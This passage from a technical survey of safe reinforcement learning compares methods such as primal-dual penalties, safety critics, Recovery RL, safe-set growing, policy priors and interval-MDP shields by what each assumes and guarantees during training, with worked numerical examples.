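where $\hat V_C$ is the observed number of violations per episode. Too many violations make the penalty heavier, and fewer than the limit allows make it lighter.

For example, suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route with a reward of 12 and a failure probability of 0.3, or a slow route with a reward of 10 and a failure probability of 0.02. The limit is 0.1, the step size is 10, and the weight starts at 5. With the penalty, the fast route is worth $12 - 5 \times 0.3 = 10.5$ and the slow one 9.9, so the robot takes the fast route. In 100 episodes it fails about 30 times, which raises the weight by $10 \times (0.3 - 0.1) = 2$, to 7. The fast route is still slightly better, at 9.9 against 9.86, so the robot keeps taking it and fails about 30 more times in the next 100 episodes. The weight then rises to 9, and the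 robot switches to the slow route. By then it has failed about 60 times in 200 episodes, three times as often as the limit allows.

On the slow route, the robot fails less often than the limit allows, so the weight falls by 0.8 per batch. When it reaches 6.6, the robot goes back to the fast route. The weight keeps rising and falling within a fixed range, so its changes cancel out in the long run, and the average failure rate approaches 0.1. But the failure rate is still 0.3 in every batch on the fast route. Real algorithms change the policy gradually instead of switching routes at once, which makes the swings smaller, but the weight still rises only after failures have happened.

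A primal-dual method can therefore guarantee at most that the limit holds after convergence, or on average over a long run. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024) write that constrained-MDP methods in general are unsuitable for training directly on real robots because they often violate constraints during learning.

A fixed penalty doesn't fluctuate, but nobody knows the right size in advance. In simulations by Thananjeyan and colleagues, the best penalty for a violation ranged from 20 in one task to 3,000 in another. They found these values by testing several penalties, and on a real machine each test could cause damage.

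### A critic with a veto

A safety critic is a neural network that estimates the probability $Q_C(s,a)$ of a future violation after action $a$ in state $s$. It learns from recorded transitions, much as Q-learning does. After a step from $s$ to $s'$, the algorithm moves the estimate towards

$$c + (1-c)\,\gamma_c\, Q_C(s',a')$$

where $c$ is 1 if $s$ is a forbidden state and 0 otherwise, and $a'$ is the policy's next action. A crash first raises the estimate for the action just before it, and later updates raise the estimates for earlier actions. Danger spreads backwards, as it does in the safety game, but only through transitions that are in the data.

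The cart whose brakes fail one time in ten shows how a veto works. At $(1,1)$, the true risk is 0.01 if it brakes, 0.1 if it holds its speed, and 1 if it accelerates. Suppose the critic's estimates are 0.02, 0.12 and 0.9, and the threshold is 0.05. The policy first proposes to hold. The estimate of 0.12 is above the threshold, so the algorithm rejects the action and draws another from the policy. The second draw is to accelerate, which the algorithm also rejects because the estimate is 0.9. The third is to brake, and the algorithm accepts it because 0.02 is below the threshold. The cart brakes, and the algorithm adds the outcome to the critic's training data.

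Early in training, the critic could easily have accepted the first proposal. Holding leads to a crash only one time in ten if the cart brakes afterwards, so there is a 35% chance that ten attempts all end safely. If they do, a critic trained on those attempts has no data that would lead it to reject the action.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues reduce this danger by making the critic overestimate the risk. To the usual prediction error they add the term

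$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q_C(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q_C(s,a)\big]\right)$$

where $D$ is the recorded data and $\alpha$ a positive weight. Training makes this term small, which lowers the estimates for recorded actions and raises those for actions that the current policy would choose. An action that the policy favours but has rarely tried therefore looks more dangerous than the data alone would suggest. If the data come from the current policy itself, the two averages cancel out and so does the added caution. This is roughly the situation at the start of training.

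Their threshold depends on the failure rate $F$ in the previous round:

$$(1-\gamma)(\xi - F)$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, a limit of 0.03 and a previous failure rate of 0.01, the threshold is 0.0002. If the previous failure rate was above the limit, the threshold is negative and no action can pass. The algorithm draws up to 100 actions, and if none passes, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimate. In the first round the threshold is zero, so the agent mostly follows the ranking of an untrained critic.

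The critic also supplies the cost estimates for a primal-dual update of the policy. (The weight update printed in the paper's appendix has the wrong sign and would make the penalty lighter after too many failures.)

### How strong is the critic's guarantee?

Unlike the results for ordinary primal-dual methods, the main theorem of Bharadhwaj and colleagues covers every policy during training. With high probability, the failure probability of each new policy is at most

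$$\xi + \zeta - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\sqrt{2\kappa}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\zeta$ is the error in the measured failure rate, and $\Delta$ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the change in risk. The number $\kappa$ limits how far one update can move the policy, and $\varepsilon_C$ is the largest average change in risk that the new policy's actions cause in any state.

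The experiments used $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\kappa = 0.01$, which makes the last term about $1{,}400\,\varepsilon_C$. A change in risk of only 0.001 in a single state adds 1.4 to the bound, and a bound above 1 rules nothing out because a probability can never exceed 1. The overestimate can cancel this term only if $\Delta$ is at least 14 times as large as $\varepsilon_C$, which the algorithm cannot check before it updates the policy. In the worst case, $\varepsilon_C$ is 2 and $\Delta$ would have to be at least 28, which is impossible because the estimates are probabilities.

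A second theorem bounds the total number of failures. If the designer lowers the limit over time in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, the total after $T$ steps grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, so training four times as long at most doubles the bound. The failure rate tends to zero in the long run, but the theorem gives little protection in the first few hundred episodes.

Failures also occurred early in training, even with a limit of zero. Bharadhwaj and colleagues blame the inaccuracy of the untrained critic, and acknowledge that stopping after 100 draws breaks the guarantee in this phase. They report that the failure rate fell below the limit after about 500 episodes. An agent that met a limit of 0.03 from the start would have failed about 15 times by then.

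Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks. A point robot and a car each had to avoid traps, and a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. In the other two tasks, a robot arm had to push a block without toppling it or without pushing it out of bounds. The agents received no failure data beforehand and had to learn from a signal given whenever they failed. The researchers write that avoiding every failure is impossible under these conditions. The walking robot, however, started with a controller that could keep it standing.

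With a limit of 0.03, the method had up to 50% fewer failures than earlier methods and earned a similar or higher reward. One of those earlier methods measured uncertainty by the disagreement among 20 critics, so the comparison suggests that the deliberate overestimate helps. However, changing the weight $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 5 made almost no difference. The results are averages of four runs.

### Recovery RL and its recorded failures

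Recovery RL, the method of Thananjeyan and colleagues, gives the critic examples of failure before the agent starts learning. People or simple programs produce these violations on purpose. In the navigation tasks, a program placed the agent at random and drove it into the nearest obstacle. The algorithm uses the recordings to train both the critic and a recovery policy, which is trained only to lower the estimated risk. During learning, a separate task policy proposes actions to earn reward. When the critic's risk estimate for a proposed action is above a threshold, the recovery policy chooses the action instead.

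The recordings contained many violations:

| Task | Recorded steps | Steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 |
| Maze from images | 20,000 | 3,466 |
| Lifting a block from a group | 20,000 | 363 |
| The same with a moving obstacle | 20,000 | 896 |
| Real robot arm avoiding obstacles | 6,000 | 649 |

The results count only violations during the learning that followed the recordings, so they leave out 649 violations recorded on the real robot, a research version of the da Vinci surgical system. Recording violations can still be worthwhile, because a supervised bump into a plastic obstacle may do much less harm than an accident at full speed. The method may also need fewer examples than Thananjeyan and colleagues used. In the first block-lifting task, it still worked well with 1,000 recorded steps, which would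 contain about 18 violations if the proportion stayed the same.

The Recovery RL paper scored each method by dividing its number of successes by its number of violations, after adding 1 to both. Recovery RL's score was 2 to 20 times the next best method's in simulation and 3 times on the real robot. It was also among the methods with the fewest violations in every simulated task. The score can still favour an agent with more successes over one with fewer violations, since 899 successes with 29 violations give the same result as 29 successes with none.

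The critic's threshold is also less strict than it looks, because the critic discounts future violations heavily. In the first navigation task, the discount factor was 0.8 and the threshold was 0.3. A violation certain to happen in six steps counts as $0.8^6 \approx 0.26$, so the agent may still take the action that leads to it. The recovery policy takes over when the violation is closer, provided there is still time to avoid it.

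The remaining violations had different causes in different tasks. The recovery policy was already in control during more than 80% of them in the simulated maze and more than 95% in the first block-lifting task. In those cases the critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy could not avoid it or took over too late. On the real robot, the recovery policy was not in control during any of the recorded violations. The critic had failed to detect the danger, so better recovery actions alone would not have prevented those collisions.

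Thananjeyan and colleagues credit each outcome to the action that the task policy proposed, even if the recovery policy replaced it. For post-shields, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends crediting the executed action instead. In Thananjeyan and colleagues' tests, an agent that learned only from executed actions rarely completed its task. It kept proposing the same unsafe actions because it never learned what happened when it proposed them.

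One version of the recovery policy learns a model of the environment and plans with it, while another uses only the critic and is strictly model-free. The version with a model did much better in the block-lifting tasks. Neither version has a formal guarantee for training or for the final policy, and Thananjeyan and colleagues leave such guarantees to future work.

### Soft barriers on a learned model

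A barrier function can also support a limit on probability. In the usual construction, the designer looks for a function $B$ that is never negative, is at least 1 in every forbidden state, and does not rise on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[B(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t\big] \le B(s_t)$$

If every run stops at its first violation, the probability of a violation is then at most the starting value $B(s_0)$, however long the runs last. The proof is the averaging argument that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use for their risk budgets, with $B$ in place of the budget.

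Checking this condition requires the distribution of next states, which an agent in an unknown environment doesn't have. *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (2022) therefore learns a generative model, which produces random next states that resemble the real ones. The model is a discrete-time stochastic differential equation, which adds random noise to a predicted movement. Because the method learns a model, it is model-free only in the looser sense.

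The method is called bilevel because it nests one optimization problem inside another. The lower problem expresses the chance constraint through a soft barrier function for the generative model. The upper problem improves the policy's reward and fits the generative model. The algorithm solves both problems together, adjusting the policy, the model and the barrier in small gradient steps.

The resulting limit depends on the accuracy of the learned model, because errors add up over an episode, as they do with an estimated Lyapunov function. If the average of $B$ can rise by 0.001 per step in the true environment, a limit of 0.05 becomes 0.15 over 100 steps. The barrier therefore supports a guarantee about the final policy, if the model is accurate by then, but not about the exploration that produced the model.

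### Testing the policy after training

The remaining option is to measure a policy's risk once it has stopped changing. The 2026 paper *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* does this without a known model. Its guarantees are "probably approximately correct", which means that they hold with a stated confidence ("probably") and allow a certain rate of violations ("approximately").

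The method first trains the agent with ordinary PPO for 100,000 episodes, without any protection. It then runs the policy 1,000 times and labels each run safe or unsafe. A neural network compresses the camera image of each state into a short list of numbers, and the method fits two linear barrier functions to these lists. One marks a strict safe region and the other a looser one, and together they give a lower and an upper bound on the probability of a violation. In a second training phase, also of 100,000 episodes, the agent starts from states likely to lead into the zone between the two regions, where its safety is least certain.

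The tests used Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and CartPole, a pole balanced on a cart. The bounds on the probability of a violation were:

| Test | After the first phase | After the second phase | After more ordinary PPO instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 11% to 41% | 9% to 18% | 20% to 45% |
| CartPole | 21% to 48% | 10% to 15% | 21% to 43% |

The second phase narrowed the bounds considerably. However, an existing method that trains the agent on increasingly difficult disturbances came close, with 9% to 24% for Ant and 10% to 19% for CartPole. Even the best result for CartPole allows a violation in about one run out of seven.

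The bounds may also be too optimistic. For $N$ runs with $k$ violations, a barrier function with $m$ parameters, and a permitted error probability of $\delta$, the paper computes them as

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(k + m - 1 + \sqrt{2(k+m-1)\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}}\right)$$

With one parameter and no violations, this formula gives a bound of zero after any number of runs, but no finite test can show that violations are impossible. The paper derives the formula from a theorem that gives a bound of about 0.7% in this case, for 1,000 runs and the paper's $\delta$ of 0.001.

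The guarantee also holds only if the test runs are representative of later use, and only for the policy that was tested. After every policy update, the designer would need another 1,000 runs for a new guarantee, and those runs would expose the machine to a policy of unknown risk.

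## Can a learner that starts with no knowledge avoid every violation?

Luo and Ma's agents had no violations in training, but they started from a safe policy. Most of Bharadhwaj and colleagues' agents started with neither a safe policy nor failure data, and they failed repeatedly before they learned what to avoid. A short argument shows that a better algorithm could not have prevented all of these failures.

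### Two buildings and one door

Suppose a delivery robot knows a safe route that earns a reward of 10 per trip. Along the way is a door it has never used. In building A, the door leads to a shortcut that raises the reward to 12. In building B, it opens onto a lift shaft. The buildings are otherwise identical. The argument has four premises:

1. The designer can't rule out either building beforehand.
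2. Until the robot goes through the door, it observes the same things in both buildings.
3. Nobody can find out what is behind the door without sending the robot through it.
4. A single fall counts as a failure, however unlikely it was.

The robot's decisions depend only on its observations and on chance, so the probability $p$ that it ever goes through the door is the same in both buildings. In building B, $p$ is the probability of a violation. If $p$ must be zero, the robot never uses the door in building A either, and it loses 2 on every trip.

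Tolerating a small risk hardly helps. If $p$ may be at most $\delta$, then in building A the robot keeps to the old route with probability at least $1-\delta$, and its expected loss over $K$ trips is at least

$$2K(1-\delta)$$

With $\delta = 0.01$ and 1,000 trips, the robot loses at least 1,980 of the 2,000 it could have gained.

A robot that starts with no knowledge has no safe route to fall back on. Suppose it has two actions at the start and exactly one of them is fatal. However it chooses between them, in at least one of the two possible environments it picks the fatal action with probability at least 0.5. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, call it "an impossible task" to keep every visited state safe without prior knowledge.

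Standard exploration algorithms try everything so that they don't miss reward. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) points out that their guarantees assume ergodicity, which fails if the system can break. Cautious algorithms can miss reward because they explore too little. In *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the agent starts with a belief about how its actions work and avoids those whose expected risk exceeds a limit. It never tries some actions that may be optimal, because its initial belief always puts their risk above the limit. An agent with a highly accurate initial belief could work with a limit of 0.0033, whereas one with an uninformative belief ran with a limit of 0.33. The agent with the accurate belief almost never entered unsafe states and learned faster than any other version.

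### Which premise each remedy denies

Under a smoothness assumption, the slope of the floor can change only gradually, so a level floor right up to the door rules out the building with a shaft just behind it.

A warning signal gives the robot different observations in the two buildings. The signal could be a draught under the door or a depth reading through a window, as long as the designer knows beforehand what it means.

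The designer can use a simulator to find out what is behind the door without sending the real robot through it, but only if the simulator models that part of the environment correctly.

All four premises still hold when the learner has a baseline policy. The policy gives the robot a safe first action, which solves the problem of the two unknown actions, but it contains no information about the door. To improve on the baseline, a learner needs one of the other remedies or a weaker safety requirement. Many methods use a weaker requirement that limits the average cost, so a single fall no longer counts as a failure.

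### Growing a safe set

Turchetta and colleagues use smoothness in the SafeMDP algorithm. The agent knows where each action leads, but not which states are safe. Each state has a safety margin $m(s)$ and is safe if $m(s) \ge 0$. The agent can take noisy readings of the margin in the states it visits. The readings must give the size of the margin, not just whether the agent has crashed.

The margin may change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, a property called Lipschitz continuity. Let $\ell(s')$ be a lower confidence limit on the margin at a state $s'$ in the current safe set. The algorithm certifies another state $s$ as safe if

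$$\ell(s') - L\,d(s,s') \;\ge\; 0$$

where $d(s,s')$ is the distance between them. For example, if the limit is 0.6 and the margin can change by 0.2 per metre, every state within 3 metres is safe. SafeMDP obtains the confidence limits from a Gaussian process, the same tool that Cheng and colleagues use to learn the unknown part of their equations.

The agent may enter a certified state only if it can reach that state in one step from the current safe set and can get back through certified states. Among the states the agent may enter, the algorithm finds those where a good reading could enlarge the safe set, and sends the agent to the one with the most uncertain margin.

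Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent visits no unsafe state during the entire learning process. This chance constraint is much stronger than a limit per episode. They also prove that the agent finds all the states it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy, after a finite number of readings. But the agent has to start with a set of safe states, the transition function, and correct assumptions about smoothness.

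SafeMDP was tested on a map of a 120-by-70-metre area of Mars. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the algorithm limited it to 25. In 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach. A version that didn't check whether the rover could get back soon got stuck, and one that ignored the slopes drove the rover over the edge of a crater.

The theorem does not fully cover this test. Turchetta and colleagues replaced its wide confidence intervals with ones that extend about 1.4 standard deviations on either side of the mean, and a normally distributed quantity falls below such an interval about 8% of the time. They also had to tune the Gaussian process to get both safety and useful exploration. On an unknown planet, a designer would have to choose these settings before seeing the terrain.

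### States across a gap

Suppose an unsafe canyon crosses the whole map and a safe plateau lies beyond it. If $u$ is an unsafe state in the canyon, its margin is below zero, and smoothness gives

$$m(s') \;\le\; m(u) + L\,d(s',u) \;<\; L\,d(s',u)$$

for every state $s'$ on the near side. A reading at $s'$ can certify states up to a distance of at most $m(s')/L$, which is less than the distance to $u$. The plateau is further away than the canyon, so no reading on the near side can certify it.

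Even if the designer told the rover that the plateau was safe, the rover would still have to drive through the canyon to reach it. The theorem's claim of complete exploration therefore covers only states connected to the starting set by a safe path.

A safe path can also have margins too small for the agent to certify it. If neighbouring cells are 1 metre apart and $L$ is 0.2 per metre, the agent can certify the next cell from the current one only if the current cell's margin is at least 0.2. A passage whose cells all have a margin of 0.1 is safe, but the agent will never cross it.

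Some methods also allow for unknown transitions. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) starts from a safe set and keeps a list of the outcomes each action could still have. An action is safe if all of these outcomes lie in the safe set, even if the agent doesn't yet know which one will happen. The method again requires information that limits the possible outcomes.

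### A faster algorithm with the same assumptions

The time to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of readings, which is a problem for a rover with a small computer. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) instead estimates the margin at each state by averaging the readings taken within a distance $\lambda$. A new reading changes only the running totals of nearby states, so every update takes the same time.

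Their algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, assumes a finite set of states, known transitions, a safe starting set and a known $L$. The average at a state is off by at most $L\lambda$ plus an error from noise, which shrinks as readings accumulate. The proof of safety is an induction. If all states in the current set are safe and every margin lies above its lower confidence limit, then a newly certified state $s$ satisfies

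$$m(s) \;\ge\; m(s') - L\,d(s,s') \;\ge\; \ell(s') - L\,d(s,s') \;\ge\; 0$$

The confidence limits hold simultaneously for all states and times with probability at least $1-\delta$, so the whole run is safe with at least that probability.

The error $L\lambda$ never disappears, so the algorithm remains conservative however much data it has. In the experiments, $L$ was 0.08 and $\lambda$ was 1. The algorithm could therefore use a cell to certify its neighbour only if the cell's estimated margin was at least $0.08 + 0.08 = 0.16$. The Mars test allowed slopes of up to 29 degrees, but the rover could extend its safe set only from cells with an estimated slope below about 21.5 degrees.

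Murali and colleagues compared their algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, with an earlier one based on Gaussian processes. On a random 20-by-20 grid, neither had a violation. On a 40-by-40 map of Martian terrain, CoLSAFE-MDP explored for 0.79 seconds without a violation, while the earlier algorithm took 10.73 seconds and had one. Its learned policy also earned more reward, 0.981 per step against 0.567. The paper also claims that CoLSAFE-MDP found nearly three times as many safe states, with 1,979 certified against 674. That claim is doubtful because the map has only 1,600 cells, a sixth of which were unsafe.

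### Zero violations in an unknown CMDP

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) prove in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* that a learner can keep to a cost limit $\xi$ without knowing the transition probabilities, rewards or costs. It needs a baseline policy whose expected cost $c_0$ is strictly below the limit. With high probability, every policy it then uses, in every episode, has an expected cost of at most $\xi$.

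The algorithm estimates the CMDP by counting transitions. For actions it has rarely tried, it raises the estimated reward to encourage exploration and raises the estimated cost to keep the agent cautious. At first, the cost increases are so large that even the baseline seems to exceed the limit, so the agent repeats the baseline. Once the baseline's estimated cost, including these increases, falls below $(\xi + c_0)/2$, the agent may use any policy whose estimated cost is within the limit.

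This doesn't contradict the argument about the two buildings, because Liu and colleagues count a violation only if the expected cost of an episode exceeds the limit. Suppose the baseline's average cost is 0.2 per trip, the limit is 0.5, and a fall adds 1. The robot could then go through the door on 30% of its trips and stay within the limit in either building, even though it would fall on all of those trips in building B.

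The price of the guarantee is a very long wait. For episodes of $H$ steps and $|S|$ states, the surcharge on an action that the agent has tried $N$ times at a given step is

$$(1 + H|S|)\sqrt{Z/N}$$

where $Z$ is a logarithmic factor. Take a problem with the cart's 404 states and three actions, episodes of 10 steps, and the costs above. Even if the baseline visits the same states in every episode, the surcharges over an episode add up to $10 \times 4041\sqrt{Z/N}$, which has to fall below 0.15. For a confidence of 95%, this takes about 3.6 trillion episodes. The theorem shows that the problem can be solved in principle, but nobody could run this algorithm on a machine.

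If the designer knows that some policy with cost $c_0$ exists but not which one, a second algorithm keeps the total excess cost at or below a constant, however many episodes it runs. Earlier algorithms for the same problem had bounds that grew with the square root of the number of episodes. The second algorithm still exceeds the cost limit in its early episodes. Episodes can also offset each other in this total, so ten episodes that exceed the limit by 0.1 and ten that stay 0.1 below it count as no excess.

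### Learning from a safe policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) applies a baseline policy, called a prior policy, to robots with continuous states. This prior policy can come from an inaccurate simulator or from recorded data. The paper's algorithm, SOOPER, learns a model of the environment while it runs and uses that model to determine when the prior policy has to take over.

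At each step, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a cautious estimate of the future cost if the agent takes its proposed action and then follows the prior policy. If the sum is below the budget, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the prior policy chooses the action. For example, suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has used 6 (ignoring discounting). If the estimated future cost is 3, the agent takes its proposed action, but if it is 5, the prior policy takes over. Bastani's shield similarly returns control to its backup policy, but it forbids unsafe states rather than limiting a total cost.

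The agent practises in its learned model, where an episode ends as soon as the prior policy would have to step in. The agent then receives a low estimate of the reward the prior policy would still have earned, so it learns to avoid triggering that policy when it can safely earn more. A bonus for visiting uncertain states helps it find new safe behaviour.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode. The proof requires that the prior policy is safe, that the environment is smooth with known constants, and that the true dynamics always lie within the model's uncertainty bounds. In practice, SOOPER estimates this uncertainty from the disagreement among several neural networks, which may all be wrong in the same way.

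In five simulated tasks, agents were given prior policies trained with the wrong dynamics and then learned under the correct ones. SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training in all five, and it earned at least as much reward as the other methods that stayed within it. It also stayed within the budget when it learned from camera images, and when its prior policy was learned from 2 million recorded steps.

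The most convincing test used a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The prior policy came from a physics simulator. Over five training runs, the car roughly doubled the prior policy's reward, and its average cost stayed within the budget. Because the car was learning on the track, this is much better evidence about exploration than a test of a finished policy. The result still doesn't show that the car never touched a tyre. Wendl and colleagues leave guarantees about particular states to future work.

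### Learning from human judgments

Safe exploration also matters when the learner is a language model and people judge how harmful its answers are. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. A designer can maximize helpfulness while requiring the answers' average harmlessness to stay above a limit. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, want every policy used in training to meet this limit.

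The method is called zeroth-order because it estimates which way to change the policy without computing derivatives. It makes small random changes to the policy's parameters, and people compare the changed policies' answers with those of the original. The changed policies also have to be safe, because people see the answers they produce.

The algorithm maximizes

$$V_r(\theta) + \eta \sum_{i} \log M_i(\theta)$$

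where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, $V_r$ is its expected helpfulness, $M_i$ is the amount by which it clears harmlessness limit $i$, and $\eta$ is a small weight. As a margin approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, which pushes the policy back. (This barrier applies to whole policies, unlike a barrier certificate, which applies to states.) The algorithm uses cautious estimates of the margins and chooses each step so that no margin shrinks by more than half.

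The designer has to supply a starting policy that meets every limit. Chen and colleagues prove that, with such a start, all policies used in $T$ rounds, including the randomly changed ones, meet the limits with probability at least $1-T\delta$, where $\delta$ is the error probability allowed per round. For 95% confidence over 300 rounds, $\delta$ must be about 0.00017. The proof also assumes that the policy can always increase all of its smallest margins at once.

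In a test on a language model with 3 billion parameters, the method trained only an added component with 8 parameters. Its estimated margin stayed positive in all three training runs, while helpfulness rose from 2.39 to 2.74. A primal-dual method reached a helpfulness of 2.94, but 43.5% of its policies had a negative estimated margin.

Two other models simulated the human judges because the experiment needed about 157 million judgments over 300 rounds. Each round used 1,024 answers for the harmlessness estimate and 512 pairs of answers for the comparisons, with 256 judgments per question. The guarantee applies to averages, so a policy that meets the limit can still give some harmful answers.

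### What each method assumes and promises

The table compares these methods with the main Lyapunov, barrier and chance-constraint methods from the earlier sections. Its entry for Berkenkamp et al. (2017) is based on the summary by Wendl et al., who note that the method requires someone to reset the system at every step.

| Method | Known beforehand | Promise | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov, exact (Chow and colleagues) | transition probabilities, safe baseline | expected cost within the limit | every intermediate policy |
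| Lyapunov, neural networks (Chow and colleagues) | safe baseline | the same limit, but only approximately | no proof for training |
| Lyapunov stability (Berkenkamp and co-authors) | smooth dynamics, resets | safety with high probability | training |
| Barrier filter (Cheng and colleagues) | rough equations, valid certificate | stays in the safe set with high probability if no slack is needed | training, though surveys disagree |
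| Barrier with simulator (Zhao, He and Liu) | simulator, top speed, braking power | no violations | training |
| Learned barrier (Luo and Ma) | safe starting policy, forbidden states | no formal guarantee | none; no violations in tests |
| Barrier from transitions (Yang and colleagues) | no model or baseline | near-zero violations in tests | none |
| Primal-dual methods | no model or baseline | average cost within the limit | long run or after convergence |
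| Safety critic (Bharadhwaj and colleagues) | usually no model or baseline | a bound on failure probability that is often above 1 | every policy in training |
| Recovery RL (Thananjeyan and colleagues) | recorded violations | no formal guarantee | none |
| Soft barrier (2022) | no model or baseline | limited violation probability if the learned model is accurate | final policy |
| Growing safe set (Turchetta and colleagues; Murali and colleagues) | transitions, safe states, smoothness | no violations, with probability $1-\delta$ | whole run |
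| Baseline in unknown CMDP (Liu and colleagues) | strictly safe baseline | expected cost within the limit, with high probability | every episode |
| Policy prior (Wendl and colleagues) | safe policy, smooth dynamics | expected cost within the budget, with probability $1-\delta$ | every episode |
| Log barrier (Chen and colleagues) | safe starting policy, smooth policy class | average limits met, with probability $1-T\delta$ | every policy in training |

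Several methods in the table offer some guarantee during training, so the 2023 claim by Brorholt and colleagues that model-free methods offer no guarantees is wrong as a general statement. One of these is the exact method of Chow and colleagues, which Brorholt and colleagues count as model-free in the same passage, although it needs the transition probabilities.

The claim is nearly right about learners that start without a model, a baseline or any other information about harm. No method in the table that starts this way can rule out violations during training. The safety critic's theorem covers training, but its bound is usually too loose to be useful. The argument about the two buildings shows that no future algorithm that starts this way can guarantee zero violations and still find every harmless improvement.

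## What happens when the model is wrong or only partly known?

Suppose the floor under the cart is wet, and its speed falls only on every second braking step. A cart that starts braking at speed 3 moves 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 cells on successive steps. It needs nine cells to stop, but the model of the dry floor gives a braking distance of three.

The shield from the safety game classifies $(3,3)$ as safe. On the wet floor, a cart in that state brakes but keeps its speed and reaches $(0,3)$. The next braking step lowers its speed to 2, and the cart hits the wall. The induction proof behind the shield is still valid, but it applies only to a cart that slows down at every braking step. No proof about a model can establish that the real machine behaves like the model. Testing in a simulator with a dry floor doesn't help either, because even a million runs without a crash give no information about braking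 on a wet floor.

At speed $v$, the wet floor requires $v + 2\big[(v-1)+\dots+1\big] = v^2$ free cells. The strict barrier function $d - v^2$ would therefore have saved the cart, but only by luck, since it was calculated for the dry floor.

A designer who suspects a wet floor can add it to the model. If the model allows the brakes to fail at any step, the shield keeps the cart parked, as before. But if the designer knows that the brakes never fail twice in a row, one extra bit in the state can record whether the last braking step failed. The cart can then drive, as long as it has $v^2$ free cells ahead when it starts to brake. The shield is much less restrictive when the designer specifies precisely what might go wrong.

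Wrong probabilities do less obvious damage. Suppose the brakes fail with probability 0.2, but the model's value is 0.1. A probabilistic shield with a threshold of 0.15 then permits holding at $(1,1)$, because it computes a risk of 0.1 when the true risk is 0.2. Small errors also add up over an episode, as they do with an estimated Lyapunov function.

### Probabilities known only within a range

An interval MDP gives a range for each transition probability, such as 0.1 to 0.3, instead of a single number. The ranges usually come from data. Suppose an agent has taken an action $n$ times in some state, and a fraction $\hat p$ of these attempts led to the next state $s'$. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far $\hat p$ is likely to be from the true probability $p$:

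$$\mathbb{P}\big[\,|\hat p - p| \ge \eta\,\big] \;\le\; 2e^{-2n\eta^2}$$

Setting the right side equal to an allowed error probability $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\eta^2}$$

Estimating a probability to within 0.01 with 99% confidence takes $\ln(200)/0.0002$, or about 26,500, samples of one action in one state. Estimating it to within 0.1 at the same confidence takes about 265.

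If all the ranges have to be right at once, the designer must divide $\delta$ among them. The cart has 404 states, three actions in each state and two possible outcomes for each action, so there are 2,424 ranges. Each action in each state then needs about 65,500 samples, which makes 79 million in total. Many of these samples would have to come from states close to the wall, where a real cart would crash.

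To compute the risk of an action in an interval MDP, the shield assumes the worst probabilities that the ranges allow:

$$x_h(s) = \min_a \max_{P} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, x_{h-1}(s')$$

To find the maximum, the program first gives every outcome the lower limit of its probability range. It then adds the remaining probability to the most dangerous outcome until that outcome reaches its upper limit, continues with the next most dangerous, and stops when the probabilities sum to 1.

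For example, suppose an action leads to a crash with probability 0.1 to 0.3, to a risky state with probability 0.2 to 0.5, and to a harmless state with probability 0.4 to 0.7, and that the risk from the risky state is 0.2. The lower limits sum to 0.7. In the worst case, 0.2 of the remaining 0.3 goes to the crash and 0.1 to the risky state, so the risk is $0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.36$. In the best case, all of the remaining 0.3 goes to the harmless state, and the risk is $0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.14$.

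A robust shield judges an action by its worst-case risk, and an optimistic shield by its best-case risk. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an action with a risk between 10% and 30% when the limit is 20%. A robust shield blocks this action and an optimistic shield allows it. If the true probabilities lie within the ranges, the true risk can't exceed the worst-case risk, so the robust shield never permits an action whose true risk is above the limit. The optimistic shield can permit such an action, but it also lets the agent gather the data that would narrow the range.

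### Gathering data under a changing shield

The agent can estimate the probability ranges while it learns. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the designer knows the transition graph but none of the probabilities. The agent counts its transitions as it learns by Q-learning. Every 1,000 episodes, the program turns the counts into ranges and computes a new robust shield. The shield permits actions whose worst-case risk over the next 100 steps is at most 5%. If no action qualifies, it permits those whose risk is within one percentage point of the safest action's.

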